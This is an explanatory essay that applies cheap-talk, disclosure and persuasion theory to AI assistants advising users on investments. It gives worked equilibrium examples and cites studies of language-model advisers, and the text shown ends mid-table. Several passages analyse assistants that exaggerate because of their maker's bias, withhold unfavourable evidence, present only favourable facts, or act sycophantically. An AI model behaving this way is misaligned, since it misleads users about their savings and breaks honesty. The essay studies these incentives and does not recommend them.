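# Strategic Communication Between Users and AI Assistants That Learn Preferences Through Dialogue

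## Conversation as a game between a user and an assistant

Strategic communication, a branch of economics and game theory, studies what people tell each other when one of them knows more and the two may want different outcomes. Examples include a job applicant and a firm, a think tank and a lawmaker, and a broker and an investor. AI assistants, the chat programs that companies build on large language models, now fill the broker's role for many people. Unlike the textbook broker, an assistant usually starts out knowing little about what the user wants and has to learn it from the conversation, so both sides have information to share and both have to decide what to believe.

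### Two channels

Suppose a person with $40,000 in savings asks an assistant how much of it to put into stocks. The assistant asks when they will need the money and how they would take a large loss. They answer that they hope to buy a flat in about six years and are "fairly cautious". The assistant explains how far stock prices have fallen over periods of that length, names a fund and its yearly fee, and suggests putting half the money into it. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that 18% of the US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it. Only 3% of all US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money.

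The user tells the assistant about themselves through the preference channel, and the assistant tells the user about the world through the advice channel. The assistant cannot directly observe how cautious the user is, and a user who asks about stocks does not know the answer.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study built on the same division. The 64 participants read short stories describing investors' wishes, then played those investors. A language model first questioned them to build a profile, then discussed companies with them, one per conversation. When an error in the preference channel left the model with the wrong preferences, its advice made little difference or even steered people towards unsuitable stocks.

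### The vocabulary

The *sender* has information and sends a message, which the *receiver* reads and acts on. The user is the sender when describing their caution and the receiver when reading the recommendation. The *state* is the fact about the world that determines which action is best. Here it is what the fund charges and how badly stocks can do over six years, which the assistant knows better than the user. The *preference type* is what the user wants, such as how much loss they would accept for a bigger deposit. The user may not fully know their own type. Takayanagi and colleagues point out that an inexperienced investor may have no meaningful answer to a question about bonds versus exchange-traded funds.

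*Bias* is the gap between the action that maximises the assistant's objective and the action that is best for the user. If holding 25% in stocks would be best for the user but holding 45% would maximise the objective, the bias is 20 percentage points.

The assistant's strategy specifies what it says in every possible state, and the user's strategy specifies what they do after every possible message. The user's beliefs must be consistent with the assistant's strategy, so on receiving a message, the user infers the states in which the assistant would have sent it. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, together with the beliefs they justify, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

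*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of notes for an MIT course, has a numerical example that is easy to restate in terms of the share of a portfolio held in stocks. Suppose the assistant already knows the user's type, and the best share, θ, is 0, 25, 50 or 75%, depending on which of four states holds. The user chooses a share a, and the bias is b. The user's loss is (θ − a)², and the loss on the assistant's objective is (θ + b − a)², so each side does worse the further a is from its own target.

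In a *separating* plan, the assistant sends a different message in every state. Here, it names the true share and the user believes it. This plan works with a bias of 10 points. When the best share is 0%, an honest report falls 10 points short of the assistant's target, while a claim of 25% would overshoot it by 15. The plan fails with Wolitzky's bias of 3/16, or 18.75 points, because honesty then misses the target by 18.75 points and exaggeration by only 6.25. A user who understands that the assistant does better by exaggerating stops believing the reported share. In this example, the plan fails once the bias exceeds 12.5 points, half the distance between neighbouring states.

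*Pooling* means sending the same message in different states, or for different types, so that the receiver cannot tell them apart. The assistant might say "keep stocks low" when the best share is 0% or 25%, and "hold a good deal in stocks" when it is 50% or 75%. At Wolitzky's bias, this coarser plan is an equilibrium if, for instance, 25% and 75% were each four times as likely beforehand as 0% or 50%, but not if all four were equally likely. Theorists call equilibria of this general form partition equilibria. Users pool too, for example when cautious and bold people both describe themselves as "moderate".

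In a *babbling* equilibrium, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. For example, an assistant might give everybody the same portfolio whatever they say, so users click through its questions at random. Neither side has a reason to change as long as the other doesn't. A babbling equilibrium always exists when messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the machine learning counterpart, a channel that the agents ignore.

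### Honest and informative

A message is honest if the sender believes it, and informative if it changes what the receiver can infer. A message can easily have one property without the other. Suppose a fund is equally likely to be cheap or expensive, and the user knows which of the following rules the assistant follows.

| Assistant's rule | Message if the fund is cheap | Message if it is expensive | Honest? | User's chance that it is cheap, after the message |
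|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | "It is cheap" | "It is expensive" | Yes | 100% or 0% |
| Reversed words | "It is expensive" | "It is cheap" | No | 100% or 0% |
| Boilerplate | "All funds charge fees" | "All funds charge fees" | Yes | 50% |
| Constant praise | "It is cheap" | "It is cheap" | Only if it is cheap | 50% |

A user who knows that an assistant reverses its words can learn everything from its false statements, but would learn nothing from true boilerplate. The reversed case comes from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), where a job applicant says "my ability is low" exactly when it is high, and the firm, knowing this, gives her the right job. *Cheap Talk* compares this to an American visiting Greece, where the word for "yes" sounds like "no". It adds that in practice people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.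 A user who took the reversed words literally would believe the opposite of the truth about the fund, so how much a dishonest message informs depends on the reader.

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception separately. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state the sender believes to be the case. It is true if its meaning includes that state, and the whole truth if it names only that state. An assistant that repeats an outdated fee it believes is current is therefore honest but mistaken. Sobel shows that lies need not interfere with the exchange of information if the receiver fully expects them. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A true but partial statement can do that. Counting an assistant's false sentences is therefore a poor measure of how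 well it informs people.

### Three families of models

Most of the economic models can be classified by whether the receiver can check the message and whether the sender committed to a reporting rule before learning the state.

In cheap talk, sending a message does not itself change anyone's payoff or commit anyone to anything, and the receiver cannot verify the message. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a broker advising an investor as a typical case. An assistant that tells a user "stocks will suit you over six years" is sending much the same kind of message, and so is a user who tells the assistant they are "fairly cautious".

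In verifiable disclosure, the receiver can check the message, but the sender has not committed to what it will show. The assistant can provide the fund's fee schedule or omit it, but it cannot forge one. Users draw conclusions from an omission, and under some conditions their suspicion leads the assistant to disclose everything, a result known as unraveling.

In persuasion, or Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a known rule linking facts to messages. The user doesn't need to be able to check each message because they know the rule that produced it. For example, a maker (the company that trains and deploys the assistant) might publish and reliably enforce the rule "warn whenever the fee is above 1%". The model does not apply without that enforcement, and Wolitzky remarks that the commitment assumption is often inappropriate.

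An assistant's answers mix claims that users can check with claims that they can't. For example, an answer might state a fee, which takes a minute to look up, and then make a forecast that nobody can check. *Verification Required* (2026) criticises earlier work on language models for treating claims as either wholly uncheckable or wholly verifiable, and sets up a game in which claims can be partly credible. Models that assume one extreme or the other probably describe individual claims better than whole assistants.

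The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put these models on its 2025 research agenda. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes the sycophancy and deception of current AI models as arguably evidence of strategic behaviour. It raises the question of how AI models will choose what information to reveal as they become more strategic, and names all three families as places to look for an answer. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI has since funded a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that models, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour adapts to user preferences over time.

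### Where an assistant's incentives come from

In these models, an assistant has an incentive to do whatever its objective rewards, and its maker sets that objective, deliberately or not. An assistant can therefore have an incentive to exaggerate even though it earns no commission.

The most obvious source of bias is the maker's business. A maker that took payments from fund companies could train or instruct the assistant to favor their funds. Its recommendations would then be biased even though the assistant itself receives nothing.

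Training can create a gap between an assistant's objective and the user's interests even without a commercial motive. Developers commonly reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and ratings measure what people like. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants trusted an extroverted adviser more than a conscientious one and were more satisfied with it, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward the worse adviser. UK AISI notes that this departs from the usual economic models, in which the sender's objective is fixed, because training can change an AI sender's objective in response to its earlier actions.

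The remaining source is a wrong estimate of what the user wants. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Person, Different Advice*, using the risk question from the savings example. They drew on a US survey that asked the same people this question in 2007 and 2009; 41% changed their answer. Seven models advised 800 of these households twice, with only the risk answer different. The recommended stock share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers repeated a prompt. Some people had no doubt really changed their minds between the interviews, which took place before and after the 2008 crisis, but answers collected six months apart in a calmer period produced swings of about the same size.

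*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models rely mostly on self-reported risk tolerance, a noisy proxy for what people want, and give too little weight to factors such as the investment timeline. Having a model quantify a person's preferences does not obviously help. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels and found that no single utility function (a consistent scoring of the options) could reproduce their judgments.

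A wrong estimate and a commission can produce the same bad recommendation, and the user cannot tell from one answer which one caused it. More conversation can correct a wrong estimate. In a scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, a client's answer caused a swing of 33.5 points, which fell to 1.9 after one clarifying question and the client's correction. There is no reason to expect a clarifying question to similarly reduce the effect of a commission.

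This analysis treats the assistant as if it had preferences, meaning that across many states it sends the messages that a sender with a given objective would choose. The term implies nothing about feelings or intentions. For example, *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that the GPT model it tested had a moderately aggressive default profile and the Llama model a more cautious one. One can call these profiles preferences for more or less risk without assuming that anyone wanted them.

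The evidence is mixed on whether the shorthand predicts anything new. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, and a single ranking for each model and subject predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The paper also reports a gap between those rankings and the models' behaviour, so researchers would do better to infer the objective behind an assistant's advice from the advice itself.

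### What an equilibrium model can show

Equilibrium models use each side's objective and knowledge to identify which patterns of communication could last once both sides understand them, and which can be ruled out. For example, if the assistant's objective favours "buy the fund" over "don't buy" in every state, a user who understands this can learn nothing about the fund from the recommendation, however it is phrased. The models also show whether a change allows more or less informative communication. In the standard cheap-talk model, a smaller bias allows more.

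Game models are much weaker at predicting what will happen. Most of these games have several equilibria, and babbling is usually one of them even when both sides want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd when two such sides share a language and have no reason to lie, and they warn that "equilibrium" only means that the strategies satisfy certain technical conditions. They also note that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than the theory suggests they should. A user who has never wondered how the assistant's maker earns its money is not reasoning the way the theory assumes a receiver does.

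Training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. Babichenko and colleagues proved that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The babbling equilibrium, by contrast, takes no work to find. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) replaces the fully rational sender with a simple program that learns from the payoffs of its past messages, while the receiver stays rational. The messages such a sender ends up sending can depend on how it learns as well as on the payoffs.

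The models contain no measurements of any actual assistant. The 18.75-point bias in the stock example was an assumption. Determining whether a particular assistant is biased, and by how much, requires data on what it tells people.

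## Cheap-talk theory: claims the user cannot check

In the stock example with four possible states, an assistant with a bias of 12 percentage points could still name the best share honestly, because the smallest possible exaggeration was 25 points. Wolitzky points out that this depends on the gaps between states. If the bias stays the same and the states get closer together, the honest plan eventually fails. Real advice has no such gaps, since an assistant that thinks 30% would be best can say 31% or 35%. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the sender can still communicate when it can misstate the truth by any amount.

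### Why the user cannot learn the exact figure

Let ω be the best share of the savings to hold in stocks, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant knows ω and the user doesn't. The losses are as before, so the user wants the share actually held, a, to equal ω, and the assistant wants it to equal ω + b. Both know b.

Suppose the user believes whatever number the assistant names. With b = 0.12 and a true best share of 0.30, the assistant does best by naming 0.42. A user who expects this subtracts 0.12 from every figure, and the assistant then does best by naming 0.54. The assistant always gains by adding back whatever the user subtracts, plus another 0.12. So for any b above zero, there is no equilibrium in which the user always learns ω.

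Messages can still be credible if the actions they lead to are far enough apart that exaggerating would overshoot. For any two neighbouring actions that the user chooses in an equilibrium, there is a boundary state at which the assistant is indifferent between them. Below it the assistant prefers the lower action, and above it the higher one, so each action corresponds to its own unbroken range of states. The lower action cannot exceed the boundary state, because the user chooses it on learning that ω is below the boundary. The midpoint of the two actions is b above the boundary. The two actions must therefore be at least 2b apart, so only finitely many actions fit between 0 and 1.

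### Intervals that grow by 4b

Call the boundary state t. The assistant's target there is t + b. If it strictly preferred the upper action at t, it would also prefer it at states just below t, and would switch messages there. If it strictly preferred the lower action, it would switch at states just above. So it must be indifferent, which with quadratic losses means that its target is midway between the two actions:

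t + b = (lower action + upper action) / 2

A user who knows only that ω lies in some interval loses least, on average, by choosing the midpoint. If the interval below t has length ℓ and the one above has length ℓ′, the two actions are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. Putting these into the equation gives t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, and therefore

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. So ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N. This has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest number that satisfies this is

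N(b) = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

At a bias of 0.25 or more, N(b) is 1 and the assistant can convey nothing. At smaller biases, low recommendations are more precise than high ones. An assistant that wants the user to hold more stocks than they should has little reason to understate the share, so the user can take a recommendation to hold almost none almost literally. A recommendation to hold a lot has to cover a wider range of states.

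Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a wider class of preferences than quadratic losses, and showed that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. The theorem was correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the existence proof and repaired it.

### A bias of 12 points, worked in full

With b = 0.12, two intervals are possible because 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 1 = 0.48, which is less than 1. Three are not possible because 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 = 1.44. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the second has length 0.74. In effect, the assistant says "low" when the best share is under 26% and "high" when it is over 26%. The user holds 13% in stocks after the first message and 63% after the second.

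When the best share is at the boundary of 26%, the assistant's target is 38%, midway between 13% and 63%. If the best share is 20%, the target is 32%. The assistant would like to move the user up from 13%, but the only other message would move them to 63%, which is much further from the target, so it truthfully says "low".

Within an interval of length ℓ, the user's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The user's expected loss is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. A user who ignored the assistant and kept an estimate of 50% would have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The square roots of these losses give a typical error of 19 percentage points with the assistant's message and 29 without it.

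Vagueness hurts the assistant's objective just as much. The user's errors average out to zero within each interval, so the assistant's expected loss is the user's loss plus b². That comes to 0.0496 here, compared with 0.0977 under babbling and only 0.0144 if the user learned ω exactly. *Truthful AI Advisors*, in which Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) use this game as a benchmark for language models, gives the exact values for several biases:

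| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Longest interval | User's expected loss | Assistant's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.740 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

Even a bias of one point leaves only seven usable messages, and the vaguest of them covers more than a quarter of all states.

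Both sides would be better off if the assistant could commit to telling the truth. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) notes that truth-telling is the best rule for this sender if it can commit to one in advance. A user who simply believed the inflated share would also do better than the equilibrium user, missing by at most 12 points and losing at most 0.0144, less than half the equilibrium user's 0.0352. But believing the report isn't an equilibrium, because a user who knows about the 12 points would do better still by subtracting them.

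### Which biases more conversation can shrink

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the assistant already knows exactly what the user wants, and its advice is still vague. Clarifying questions can therefore reduce bias that comes from misreading the user, but not bias that comes from the maker's interests.

Suppose 8 points of a 12-point bias come from the maker's interest and 4 from a misreading. Better preference learning can remove the 4 points, which, according to the table, allows a third interval and lowers the user's loss from 0.0352 to 0.0263. Further questions cannot lower it more. If all 12 points came from misreading, questions could in principle reduce the loss to zero.

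This calculation assumes that the user knows the size and direction of the misreading, as they might if the assistant were known to treat everyone as bolder than they are. More often neither side knows. The assistant then sincerely recommends a share that is 4 points too high, and a trusting user takes it and loses 0.0016. The user would lose far more, 0.0132, in a known conflict of the same size, because they would no longer trust the recommendation. The cheap-talk model therefore describes commercial bias better than honest mistakes.

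*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) makes a related distinction between a mismatch of objectives and a loss that arises because the prompt, or the system's reading of it, cannot express every difference that matters. It uses cheap talk only as an analogy, and its results do not depend on either side playing an equilibrium.

Learning more about the user can also make a conflict worse. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026), the sender's and receiver's targets both depend on a second quantity, but to different degrees. Each interval is then 4dx longer than the one before, where x is what the players believe about that quantity and d measures how differently it affects them. If the quantity were the user's wealth, and the maker's interest in selling stocks rose with it, a user who revealed that they were rich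 would get vaguer advice about stocks.

### Two funds and a known motive

The assistant's target, ω + b, moves with the state, so its objective partly aligns with the user's. But many makers gain whenever the user buys, whatever the state. If there is only one fund, an assistant with that objective can say nothing credible about it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) showed in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that adding a second fund makes credible claims possible.

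Their simplest example has a seller with two products. Suppose the assistant's maker earns the same from either of two funds. The assistant knows the quality of each, the user knows how much they value keeping their money, and all three numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Without advice, each fund has an expected quality of 1/2, and the user buys with probability 1/2. If the assistant names the better fund, that fund has an expected quality of 2/3, and the probability of a sale rises to 2/3. The assistant gains nothing by naming the worse fund, because the user is equally likely to buy whichever one it names. The user's expected payoff also rises, from 0.63 to 0.72.

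The assistant's maker may well earn more from one fund than from the other. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, the sender cares four times as much about raising the audience's opinion of one thing as of another. Applied to an assistant that favors fund A over fund B in this way, the example implies that the user heavily discounts praise for A. Saying "A is strong" raises the user's estimate of A from 0.50 to only 0.56 and lowers the estimate of B to 0.26. Saying "B is strong" raises the estimate of B to 0.74 and lowers that of A to 0.44. Four times the estimate of A plus the estimate of B is 2.5 either way, so the assistant has no reason to lie.

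Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative equilibrium of this kind exists whenever there are at least two dimensions and the sender's motive is known and does not depend on the state. If the motive is also linear, the sender can reveal almost all the information in every direction but one. For example, if an assistant gains equally from praising either of two funds, the user could learn how the funds compare but not whether they are good overall. Users who suspect an assistant of pushing products might therefore reasonably consider its comparisons but ignore its overall praise.

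The sender gains when it prefers the user to have a high opinion of one thing and a low opinion of another, rather than middling opinions of both. An assistant that had to satisfy the user about both would prefer to say nothing, yet the informative equilibrium would still exist. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are reasonable, since they violate the sender's "right to remain silent".

The user also has to know the motive, including the weights. Wolitzky also objects that an indifferent sender has no positive reason to let its message depend on the state. If the maker had a slightly better margin on one fund this month and users didn't know, that margin could decide the recommendation. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that small departures from their assumptions create only small gains from misreporting, but a small gain is enough to sway an indifferent sender.

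In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) found the most that a sender with a known, state-independent motive can get from cheap talk. Their example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms also works for an assistant advising a user on two funds, A and B. Exactly one fund suits the user, and each is equally likely to do so. The assistant's objective is worth 0 if the user buys nothing, 1 if they buy A and 2 if they buy B. The user buys a fund only if they are at least 75% sure it suits them.

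Plain honesty fails because the assistant would always recommend B. It can fix this by recommending B whenever B is right and also one time in three when A is right, which makes the recommendation of B less reliable. After hearing "B", the user is exactly 75% sure that B is right and buys it half the time, so the recommendation is worth 2 × ½ = 1 to the assistant. The assistant recommends A only when A is right, so the user always follows that recommendation, which is also worth 1. Lipnowski and Ravid show that 1 is the most such a sender can achieve here. The user can therefore rely more on a recommendation of A, the fund the maker likes less, than on a recommendation of B.

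In another of their models, a broker earns a fee on every trade, whether the investor buys or sells. The investor starts with the holding that seems best without advice. In the equilibrium that is best for both sides, the broker says only whether the ideal holding is above or below the median. With a uniform state, an investor who holds 50% and pays a fee of 0.05 per unit traded moves to 30% or 70%. The message does not depend on the fee, so cutting the fee makes the investor better off without reducing the information they get. A maker with this motive would want users to trade more in either direction, so a check for a tilt towards stocks would miss it.

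### Longer conversations

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. It characterised the equilibrium payoffs of all such two-person games, assuming that messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. One device it uses is a joint lottery, a random draw that neither side can control.

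Vijay Krishna and John Morgan applied the idea to Crawford and Sobel's game in 2004. When b = 0.10, the best equilibrium with one message has intervals of 0.30 and 0.70, and the user's expected loss is 0.0308. Suppose instead that the assistant first says whether the best share is below or above 20%. If it is below, the user holds 10%. If it is above, the two sides hold a lottery that continues the conversation with probability 5/9. If the conversation continues, the assistant says whether the share is below or above 40%, and the user holds 30% or 70% accordingly. If it stops, the user holds 60%.

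When the best share is exactly 20%, the assistant's target is 30%. Saying "below" misses the target by 20 points, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" hits it with probability 5/9 and misses by 30 points with probability 4/9, which also gives an expected loss of 0.04. The assistant is therefore indifferent at the boundary, as equilibrium requires. The risk of overshooting discourages exaggeration and lets the boundary move down from 30% to 20%. The user's expected loss falls by less than 3%, to 0.0300, and the assistant's falls by the same absolute amount.

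To run the lottery, both sides could pick a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 9 would decide whether to continue. If either side picks at random, the other cannot influence the result. In a chat, people and assistants take turns, so whoever goes second can choose the outcome, and the user would always choose to continue. An ordinary chat would need an outside source of randomness to get this benefit. *Collaborative Research*, an undated project description on the structure of such conversations, reports that in many circumstances back-and-forth talk yields no additional information, even when the decision maker also has some information.

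Repeating the decision can help more than lengthening the conversation. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the quadratic game when the same two players face it repeatedly. If they are very patient, there are equilibria in which the assistant reveals the state ω and the user chooses ω + λb, with λ no greater than ½, giving the assistant part of what it wants. With b = 0.12, the user would be at most 6 points off and lose at most 0.0036 per decision, about a tenth of the one-message loss. This requires a lasting relationship and a user who can tailor the concession, so it fits someone who consults the same assistant every week better than someone who asks once about a deposit for a flat.

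### Why babbling always remains

Babbling is still an equilibrium in all these games, since neither side gains by being the only one to take the messages seriously. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, explain why the standard ways of discarding implausible equilibria don't rule it out. Those methods restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message, but a babbling assistant can send every possible message at random, so that no message is unexpected.

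One also cannot assume that the two sides will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. In the b = 0.12 example, both do better on average with two intervals than with babbling, before the assistant knows the state. But an assistant that sees a best share of 38% wants the user to hold 50%. The user holds exactly that under babbling, but would hold 63% with two intervals.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the assistant, on seeing the lowest state, would not want to prove it to the user. Here the lowest state is a best share of 0%, for which the assistant's target is 12%. Under babbling the user holds 50%, which is 38 points too many. With proof they would hold nothing, which is only 12 points too few, so the assistant would want to prove the state and babbling fails. With two intervals the user holds 13%, within a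 point of the target, and the equilibrium passes. In the uniform-quadratic game, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

Small changes to the game give the test some support. Chen and colleagues add either slight chances that the sender is simply honest and that the receiver is simply trusting, or a small penalty for lying. If higher states lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions, only equilibria that pass the test survive as the change shrinks to nothing. A maker that penalised false statements in training would be adding something like the penalty for lying.

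Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same equilibrium by assuming that both sides share an ordering of words from low to high and always respect it. Under a regularity condition that the quadratic example meets, two players who repeatedly choose the best response to each other's strategy end up in the most informative equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* shows that a sender that instead learns by reinforcement can get a higher payoff than in the best equilibrium.

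In the equilibrium that Gordon and colleagues select, a sender with an upward bias uses only the highest messages. An assistant that could say "low", "moderate" or "high" and had a bias of 12 points would never say "low". It would say "moderate" when the best share in stocks is under 26% and "high" otherwise. Sophisticated users who heard "moderate" would put 13% in stocks, while naive users would take the word literally and hold too much stock.

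Outside such orderly cases, it can be hard to tell whether babbling is the only equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium makes the receiver better off than ignoring the sender would. But they found fast methods for computing the sender's best equilibrium when there are only a few states or when the receiver has just two options, such as buying a fund or not.

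## Disclosure theory: evidence that can be withheld but not forged

If an assistant's maker gains from every sale, nothing the assistant says about a single fund is credible as cheap talk. This prediction changes almost completely if the assistant can show the fund's fee schedule or audited returns. Under the right conditions, the user learns everything even though disclosure is voluntary.

### Why silence unravels

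Let v be a fund's value to the user, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant has documents that prove v. The user invests more when their estimate of v is higher, and the assistant's objective rises with the amount invested.

Suppose the user infers nothing from silence and estimates v at the average, 0.5. The assistant then gains by showing its documents whenever v is above 0.5, so it stays silent only about funds below 0.5. A user who works this out lowers the estimate to the average of those funds, 0.25. Now the assistant gains by disclosing funds between 0.25 and 0.5 too, and the estimate falls to 0.125. This continues until the user reads silence as the worst case, v = 0, and the assistant discloses every fund better than that.

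Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that vague statements unravel in the same way. Suppose buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman's seller has no competitors and no lasting relationship with buyers, so the result doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

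*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) has a shorter proof. The assistant can always prove the exact value, so in equilibrium the user's estimate is never below the truth. A rational user's estimates are also right on average, so they can't be too high either.

Babbling can be an equilibrium in cheap talk, but Milgrom rules it out here. He notes that if a buyer resolved to ignore every report, the salesman would have no reason to make informative ones. The buyer would then be disregarding proof that bears on their own decision, so Milgrom requires buyers to act in their own interest after any report.

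The argument needs several assumptions:

- The user can check the evidence for free, and the assistant cannot lie about it.
- Showing evidence costs the assistant nothing.
- The user knows that the assistant has the evidence. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- The user knows which way the assistant wants to move them, and every rise in their estimate helps the assistant's objective.
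- The user can take in all the evidence, and is sceptical enough to treat missing evidence as bad news.

### When the assistant might not know

An assistant that doesn't mention a fund's exit charge may not know about it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, because managers who have no news can't prove it.

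Let q be the probability that the assistant has evidence of v. It discloses values above some threshold y and withholds the rest. At the threshold it must be indifferent, so y equals the user's estimate after silence. Silence has two possible causes. With probability 1 − q there is no evidence, and the fund is worth 0.5 on average. With probability qy there is evidence of a value below y, and the fund is worth y/2 on average. Therefore

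y = [(1 − q) × ½ + qy × y/2] / [(1 − q) + qy]

When q = 0.5, this simplifies to y² + 2y − 1 = 0, so y = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An assistant with evidence stays silent about the worst 41% of funds. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, gives the equation for any distribution. For the uniform one, the solution is

y = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

which falls to zero as q approaches one.

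| Probability that the assistant has evidence | It discloses values above | Chance of silence | Share of silences that are concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |

The threshold falls slowly at first. Even if the user is 99% sure that the assistant has the evidence, the assistant can still hide it for the worst 9% of funds. At q = 0.5, the user values a concealed fund at 0.41, although such funds are worth 0.21 on average. This hurts assistants that have no evidence, because the user lowers the estimate of their funds from 0.50 to 0.41.

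In practice, q depends on what the user thinks the assistant can find out. It is probably low for an obscure contract term and close to one for a published fee if the assistant can search the web. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves in general that a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence, in a sense the paper defines, responds less favourably to every message, whatever the receiver's preferences. A naive user may instead respond more favourably, reasoning that such a well-informed assistant would have mentioned any exit charge.

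### Costs and limited attention

Disclosure can also be difficult or risky. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose patient would need years of medical training to understand the doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. For an assistant, disclosure might require a longer answer that users rate lower, or expose its maker to legal risk.

Jiang describes Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure has a fixed cost c. If the assistant discloses only values above x, the user estimates a fund's value at x/2 when the assistant is silent, while disclosing a fund worth x yields x − c. The two are equal when x = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the assistant stays silent about the worst 20% of funds, even though the user knows it has the evidence.

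*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines both explanations by treating missing evidence as an infinite disclosure cost. Dye's sender then has a cost of either zero or infinity, and only the sender knows which. The paper also gives an equation for the threshold when evidence may be missing and disclosure has a fixed cost. At q = 0.5, a cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.52.

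Full disclosure can occur even when disclosure is costly. If disclosure cost a tenth of the fund's value instead of a fixed 0.1, even the owner of a poor fund would keep nine-tenths of its value by disclosing, and unraveling would still occur. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is an equilibrium if the cost never exceeds the value. So it matters whether disclosing bad news costs more, relative to the value it reveals, than disclosing good news.

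Users also have limited attention. Milgrom studies a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In equilibrium the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. If an assistant lists three strengths of a fund, a sophisticated user should assume that its other features are no better than the weakest of the three. Unraveling stops because the buyer cannot tell a salesman who is hiding a terrible fact from one who has run out of room.

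### True statements chosen for one user

The assistant has to know what the user cares about to choose the most persuasive facts. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a seller who can learn this. The product has two attributes, its worth to the user is their sum, and the seller can show only one. A seller who knows the user's tastes shows the attribute that this user will like more. Without that knowledge, the seller might as well pick at random.

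Suppose each attribute is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, with all values equally likely, and the one on show is worth 0.6. A wary user realises that the hidden attribute must be worth less than 0.6, puts it at 0.3 and values the product at 0.9. An unwary user puts the hidden attribute at the overall average of 0.5 and values the product at 1.1. If the user's best alternative is worth 1, only the unwary user buys. Averaging over all possible products gives the following results at a fixed price:

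| What the user sees | Chance of buying | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A random attribute | 50% | 1.125 |
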